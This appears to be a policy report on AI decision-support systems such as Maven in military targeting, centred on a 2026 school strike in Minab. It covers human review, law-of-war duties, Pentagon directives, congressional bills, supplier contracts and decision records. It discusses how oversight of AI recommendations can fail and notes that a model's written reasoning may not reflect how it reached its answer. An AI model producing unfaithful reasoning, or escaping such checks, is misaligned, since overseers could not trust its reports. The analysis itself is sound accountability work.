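| Busy days | Time per target holds up and a queue forms | Every target gets a decision on time, and reviewers catch fewer false ones |
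| Rejected targets | They stay off the list until new evidence arrives | They return unchanged, or a superior approves them anyway |

No single row is conclusive. A reviewer may open an image without looking at it properly, and an experienced reviewer may need only a minute to identify a tank in an open field. But if reviewers approved nearly all the inserted false targets, it would be hard to argue that their approval was a real check.

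These observations also miss whatever the tool never shows a reviewer. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving parts of the judgement into the system. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has already removed the alternatives, the commander can weigh the remaining options carefully and never learn that there were others. The article mostly blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty. To look for such gaps, a headquarters could regularly have analysts work through a small sample of the raw data without the tool and compare their options with the tool's.

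CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer for responsible AI who records system flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. Those records should also include the bad recommendations that reviewers rejected, because otherwise it is impossible to calculate what share of the system's errors reviewers catch.

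## Assigning responsibility and investigating errors

Records of rejected recommendations help a unit improve its reviews, but when a bad target passes review and people die, someone has to answer for it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that legal responsibility rests with people and governments and can't pass to a machine. It also describes a "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour may reflect choices by the engineers who built it, the staff who supplied its data and the officers who used it, so each can blame another. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know each person's duties and actions.

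### Three legal duties applied to one recommendation

Suppose a tool labels a warehouse an ammunition store with 80 per cent confidence, recommends it as a target, and estimates that a strike would kill three civilians. Whoever approves the target has three duties under the law of war.

Under the principle of distinction, as set out in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse full of artillery shells passes that test, but one that the army emptied last year probably doesn't. The law sets no percentage of certainty that a target label must reach. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the law presumes that it is in civilian use.

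Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The tool's estimate of three deaths assumes that its label is right. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the building is a market hall, where a strike would kill 60 people, the average is:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 14.4 deaths

The law doesn't prescribe this calculation, and lawyers usually treat doubt about a target as a matter of verification. But an officer who weighs three deaths against the value of the shells could be using a figure that is far too low. The tool also can't determine how many deaths would be excessive, because that depends on a judgement about what the shells are worth.

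The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If a drone can inspect the warehouse within the hour and the shells will still be there, the officer should wait for the drone. If a missile launcher is about to fire, a quick check may be all that is feasible.

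The duty to check a target continues after approval. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, reports that three missiles hit the school compound one after another, and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. It is uncertain how many hit the school itself. If the missiles were already in flight together, nobody may have had a chance to reconsider.

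The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, but Just Security describes these provisions as customary law, which binds states that have not signed.

It is less clear whether a force can cite its own speed as a reason for checking less. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that it can't, because a force that chooses a method that leaves little time for verification has created the time pressure itself. Speed may have military value, for example when an enemy fleet could disperse by the afternoon, but that hardly justifies skipping a check on a building beside the base.

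### What an honest mistake excuses

Lawyers separate two questions about a mistaken strike: whether the state broke the law, and whether any individual committed a crime.

Interpretations of the principle of distinction differ on honest mistakes. Suppose an officer studies a week-old image, sees army lorries outside a building and orders a strike on what turns out to be a clinic. On a strict reading, the attack violated the principle because the building was civilian, though the officer may not be to blame. Just Security explains that the United States accepts a good-faith belief if it was reasonable when the officer acted, so on the US reading the strike was lawful.

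The two readings differ less over Minab. A belief based on an old record isn't reasonable if a feasible check would have corrected it, and failing to make that check is a separate violation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* therefore says the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". It adds that a government violating the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation. This duty doesn't depend on first finding an individual guilty.

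Relying on software does not change these tests, but it affects what counts as reasonable. SIPRI finds broad agreement that officers may use automated tools to help them meet their legal duties, but not on how far they may do so. An officer has a good defence if the force had tested the tool on similar targets, the data was recent and there was no time for another check. The defence is weak if the officer ignored a warning from the tool. Citing the tool's recommendation is then much like citing a sergeant's, which has never been a sufficient defence by itself.

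Criminal liability depends on what the person knew or intended. Just Security argues that under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, even gross negligence falls short of a war crime, and that the Minab strike as first reported would not be one. Human Rights Watch says that recklessness is enough. The difference would matter for an officer who thought "there may be civilians in there by now" and approved the strike anyway.

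For US personnel, a charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. They do not have to prove that the person intended to hit a school. But according to Just Security, Article 92 covers only uniformed service members. It would not apply if a civilian analyst or a contractor's engineer made the decisive mistake.

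That analysis relies on the preliminary findings. If accurate, CNN's later report that commanders bypassed warnings about old data would strengthen a case for dereliction, but it doesn't show that any of them knew the building was a school.

### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets rules for testing and review.

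In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that these rules apply to weapons but not to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options for a commander. They attribute this gap to a flawed assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still gives the order. The software may have determined which targets that person sees before they give it.

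The boundary is not always clear. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds possible targets and shows them to an operator, who selects among them. Maven does much the same, but it is a separate platform that serves many weapons. SIPRI notes that the Patriot can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. When Maven sends firing orders directly to an artillery unit after a person approves them, a lawyer could argue that the platform and the guns form one weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that way.

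The gap also limits what Congress learns. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision from the U.S. Congress, requires the defence secretary to tell legislators about waivers of the directive. A tool outside the directive needs no waiver, so the secretary has no waiver to report.

The Pentagon says the existing rules are enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported. Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that any system the department buys must comply with the law of armed conflict, according to a transcript from Capitol Releases. Under US joint doctrine, targeting officers should also use current data and not simply accept a database label. Military lawyers check targets at each level of command.

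Minab gives this position some support, since staff who had followed that doctrine would probably have spared the school. A new directive would not have helped if commanders had bypassed it too. But the memo's case is strongest on the tool itself, which the targeting rules barely cover. They don't specify how often the tool's recommendations must be right, who must approve a new version, or what it must log.

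The memo's proposed remedies vary in quality. Mandatory legal reviews and logs would be straightforward. The memo also proposes holding a named individual accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force, which would make it harder for the many people involved to blame one another. However, a named officer who has three minutes per target and no power to reduce the number of targets may only be a convenient person to punish. The memo also recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With 1,000 targets a day, that would require far more reviewers or far fewer targets.

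Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

### US policy up to December 2026

Pentagon policy over the past year has mostly promoted faster AI adoption. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

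Meanwhile, the Pentagon was losing the staff whose job was to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. In an April letter to Hegseth, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that he had closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets. Crow and Warren, two Democrats, also wrote to Hegseth, citing reports that about 90 per cent of the civilian-harm mission is gone. Both letters come from his critics. The Pentagon's own inspector general, a better source, found in a May report that leaders had "withheld access" to the tools that track the programme's progress, according to ProPublica.

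On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum states that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for how they use AI. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly-fire deaths caused by decision-support systems' recommendations. No revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap remains.

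Congress may close this gap by law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill as they stood in July.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support tools | Orders the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to them | Covers military AI used in targeting, in two tiers of risk |
| Human control | Asks for requirements on responsibility and intervention | Commanders must be able to understand, supervise and stop a system's use of force |
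| Training | Part of the revised directive | Staff must practise questioning and overriding the output |
| Errors | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures |

The House text names systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls that a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but warns in the same article that Congress may be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. Tying testing rules to measured performance would partly address his concern. A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin does this for autonomous weapons, allowing a waiver only if the system's error rate is no higher than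 a trained operator's.

Congress usually votes on the final bill in December or January, after negotiators from the two chambers agree on one text, so any of these provisions could still be dropped. None of the Senate proposals specifies what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI, or requires a review of AI's role when civilians die. Just Security also criticises them for ignoring the pace of strikes. A Senate proposal from Adam Schiff would require a named accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements". If a class can include a thousand targets, naming one commander could cover a whole day's target list.

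Legislators also lack basic facts. Early in the Iran war, the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI there, according to the NOTUS headline *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The five people listed in the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), came from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon, so the commission couldn't get official answers. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions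 for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask about AI targeting and civilian protection.

The Pentagon is still expanding its use of autonomous systems. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### What suppliers can forbid or inspect

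A company can limit how the military uses its model mainly by writing prohibitions into the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contractual prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon said it had no plans to remove people from decisions to attack but would not let a supplier set conditions.

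There are good arguments both for and against letting suppliers limit how the military uses their products. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and a commander can't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product in the middle of a war. But a supplier knows where its product fails, and helicopter makers also state what their machines can't safely do. *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, called it "reasonable" for a contractor to raise what the military should and shouldn't do. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric".

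Anthropic's two limits, on spying on Americans and on autonomous weapons, would not have stopped a mistake like Minab, because neither covers a tool that ranks foreign buildings as targets for a human to approve. The year's fiercest argument over military AI was therefore about uses other than the one most closely linked to civilian deaths.

OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon, which allow all lawful uses of its AI but prohibit using it to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can weaken that protection by rewriting Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

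Suppliers have since lost some of their leverage. NSPM-11 directs agencies to write contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum. The Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's models by October, so even a court victory over the supply-chain designation would not restore the company's limits in Maven.

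A supplier can prohibit a use of its model more easily than it can check whether the customer complies. On a classified network, it normally sees only what the customer allows, so it may learn of a misuse from a newspaper. It also may not know how much its model contributed. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement in June that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. Claude was also part of Maven during that war. Without a log, nobody could tell which model wrote the summary that an officer read before approving a particular target.

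Contracts could provide for this without giving a company any say over military operations. The supplier would keep an exact copy of every version it delivered, report known faults, and make engineers with security clearances available to investigators.

### International talks and British rules

Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but decision-support systems have no dedicated international forum. The UN General Assembly called for informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch asked there for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have agreed safeguards, including traceability and control that people can exercise at the speed the system works. The moratorium would have covered Maven. An early moratorium is unlikely because a force that accepted it alone would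 give up a speed advantage to an enemy that didn't.

SIPRI sets out three more modest options. States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would use existing expertise but might overload a forum set up for a narrower subject. They could create a separate process, which would cost more. Or they could simply rely on existing law.

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. SIPRI notes that it is unclear whether this covers decision-support software, though the Red Cross argues that it does if the software influences how a force uses its weapons. The Ministry of Defence has partly settled the matter for itself with a 2024 directive, JSP 936, which covers AI across defence, not just in weapons, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for its safe and ethical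 use.

So a British decision-support tool falls under a policy that Maven's American users lack. But British forces face the same temptation. In Estonia in 2025, they tested ASGARD, a prototype meant to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch. A policy that covers such a tool doesn't show how thoroughly anyone reviews it.

### What a decision record must hold

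An investigator can enforce whatever rules apply only if there is a record made at the time. The table lists what that record should contain and what is publicly known about the Minab case, though the Pentagon may have more information.

| Item | What to record | Publicly known for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every source, with the date of the observation | An old military label, and imagery reportedly seven years old |
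| Model version | The exact software, settings and instructions | Nothing specific to this target |
| Output | The screen as the reviewer saw it, with rank and score | Maven reportedly "recommended" the site, in a sense nobody has explained |
| Reviewers | Each person's name, role and the checks they made | No names |
| Time spent | When each person opened and closed the file, and which images they viewed | Nothing |
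| Objections | Every note or warning, and who resolved it and why | A 2019 note in a separate tool, and reported warnings about old data |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the reason for any override | Senior commanders, reportedly for "expediency" |

With the data and model version, investigators can rerun the decision, and they need to do so many times because a language model's answers vary. Suppose they give the same model the same inputs 100 times, and the school makes the day's target list in 97 runs. They then change only the label, from "naval building" to "school", and the site makes the list in 2 of 100 runs. The old label caused the recommendation, so investigators would next establish who should have corrected it. If the site still made the list in 60 runs with the right label, the model or its instructions would also be at fault.

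The memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommends keeping a model's written reasoning. This is worth doing because it takes little effort and the reasoning may mention a document that the model misread. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The memo notes this problem and suggests that contracts could require faithful reasoning traces. For now, changing one input and checking whether the answer changes gives better evidence of a cause.

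The record must also link targets that relied on the same source or software version, so that investigators who find an outdated label can list every other target linked to it and stop any pending strikes on them. This would have been urgent at Minab, because the campaign continued for more than a month.

Filling in records by hand would leave reviewers less time for the checks themselves. At three minutes per target, records for 1,000 targets would take 50 hours, or about a fifth of the time available to a team of 20 reviewers in one 12-hour shift. If software logged everything except objections and reasons, and reviewers spent an average of 30 seconds per target on those, the share would fall to about 3.5 per cent. Some officers will also write with a future investigator in mind, entering a stock phrase such as "all sources reviewed" in every file. Investigators can check that claim against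 the log of which images each officer opened.

Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, should hold a copy of the records that nobody can alter. Otherwise the people under investigation control the evidence. The copy would need the same strict protection as a log of queries.

### The Minab inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts (usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency) study all the imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

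| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | A US strike hits the school |
| Within a week | The first two phases indicate that the US was responsible |
| March | The Pentagon announces an investigation under a general from outside Central Command |
| April | The general submits findings to Central Command |
| Early July | Nobody has ordered the third phase |
| 24 July | Senator Tim Kaine sends Hegseth seven questions, due by 14 August |
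| September | Bloomberg reports some of the findings |
| Late October | The Pentagon still hasn't published them |

Most of what outsiders know about how the inquiry was conducted comes from three anonymous sources who spoke to Cohen of CNN. They said skipping the third phase after such a notable strike was unprecedented. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved so only a handful of officers could see them, although commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them.

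A US official told CNN, as another explanation, that the investigation was meant to replace the third phase because agencies that had a role in the strike should not examine it. The official attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. The first point is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database with the old label. But the agency's analysts could have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault, and one of CNN's sources said that both inquiries could have run at the same time.

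The US Air Force's crash investigations offer a precedent. After a serious crash, it holds a confidential safety investigation to prevent another, and a separate legal investigation that it can publish. If targeting errors were handled this way, safety investigators might have warned planners within days to recheck old records of sites beside military bases, while the legal investigation took as long as it needed.

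CNN's sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 the agency's third-phase assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. That would give leaders a reason not to order another such assessment, but it doesn't prove that this was their reason.

The Pentagon was quicker after the Kabul drone strike in August 2021, when it admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Kabul was a simpler case, with one drone crew and a few hours of surveillance. Minab's complexity could explain why the investigation took until April, but it explains less well why more than six months of silence followed. The command that carried out the Minab strike is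 also reviewing the findings.

Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump told reporters that he had not read it and didn't think the US was responsible, and later said that there might never be a conclusive report. Members of both parties have pressed for its publication. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

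Kaine (2026) asked how analysts can report concerns about a target, what happens to a target after someone raises one, and why the school stayed on the list for years. The other four questions were about the report: when it would come out, how far the review had got, who still had to sign it and what criteria they were using to judge it. No reply appears to be public. Only the question about why the school stayed on the list would require the Pentagon to discuss intelligence on a particular site, so it could answer the other six without revealing anything about a satellite, an informant or a future target.
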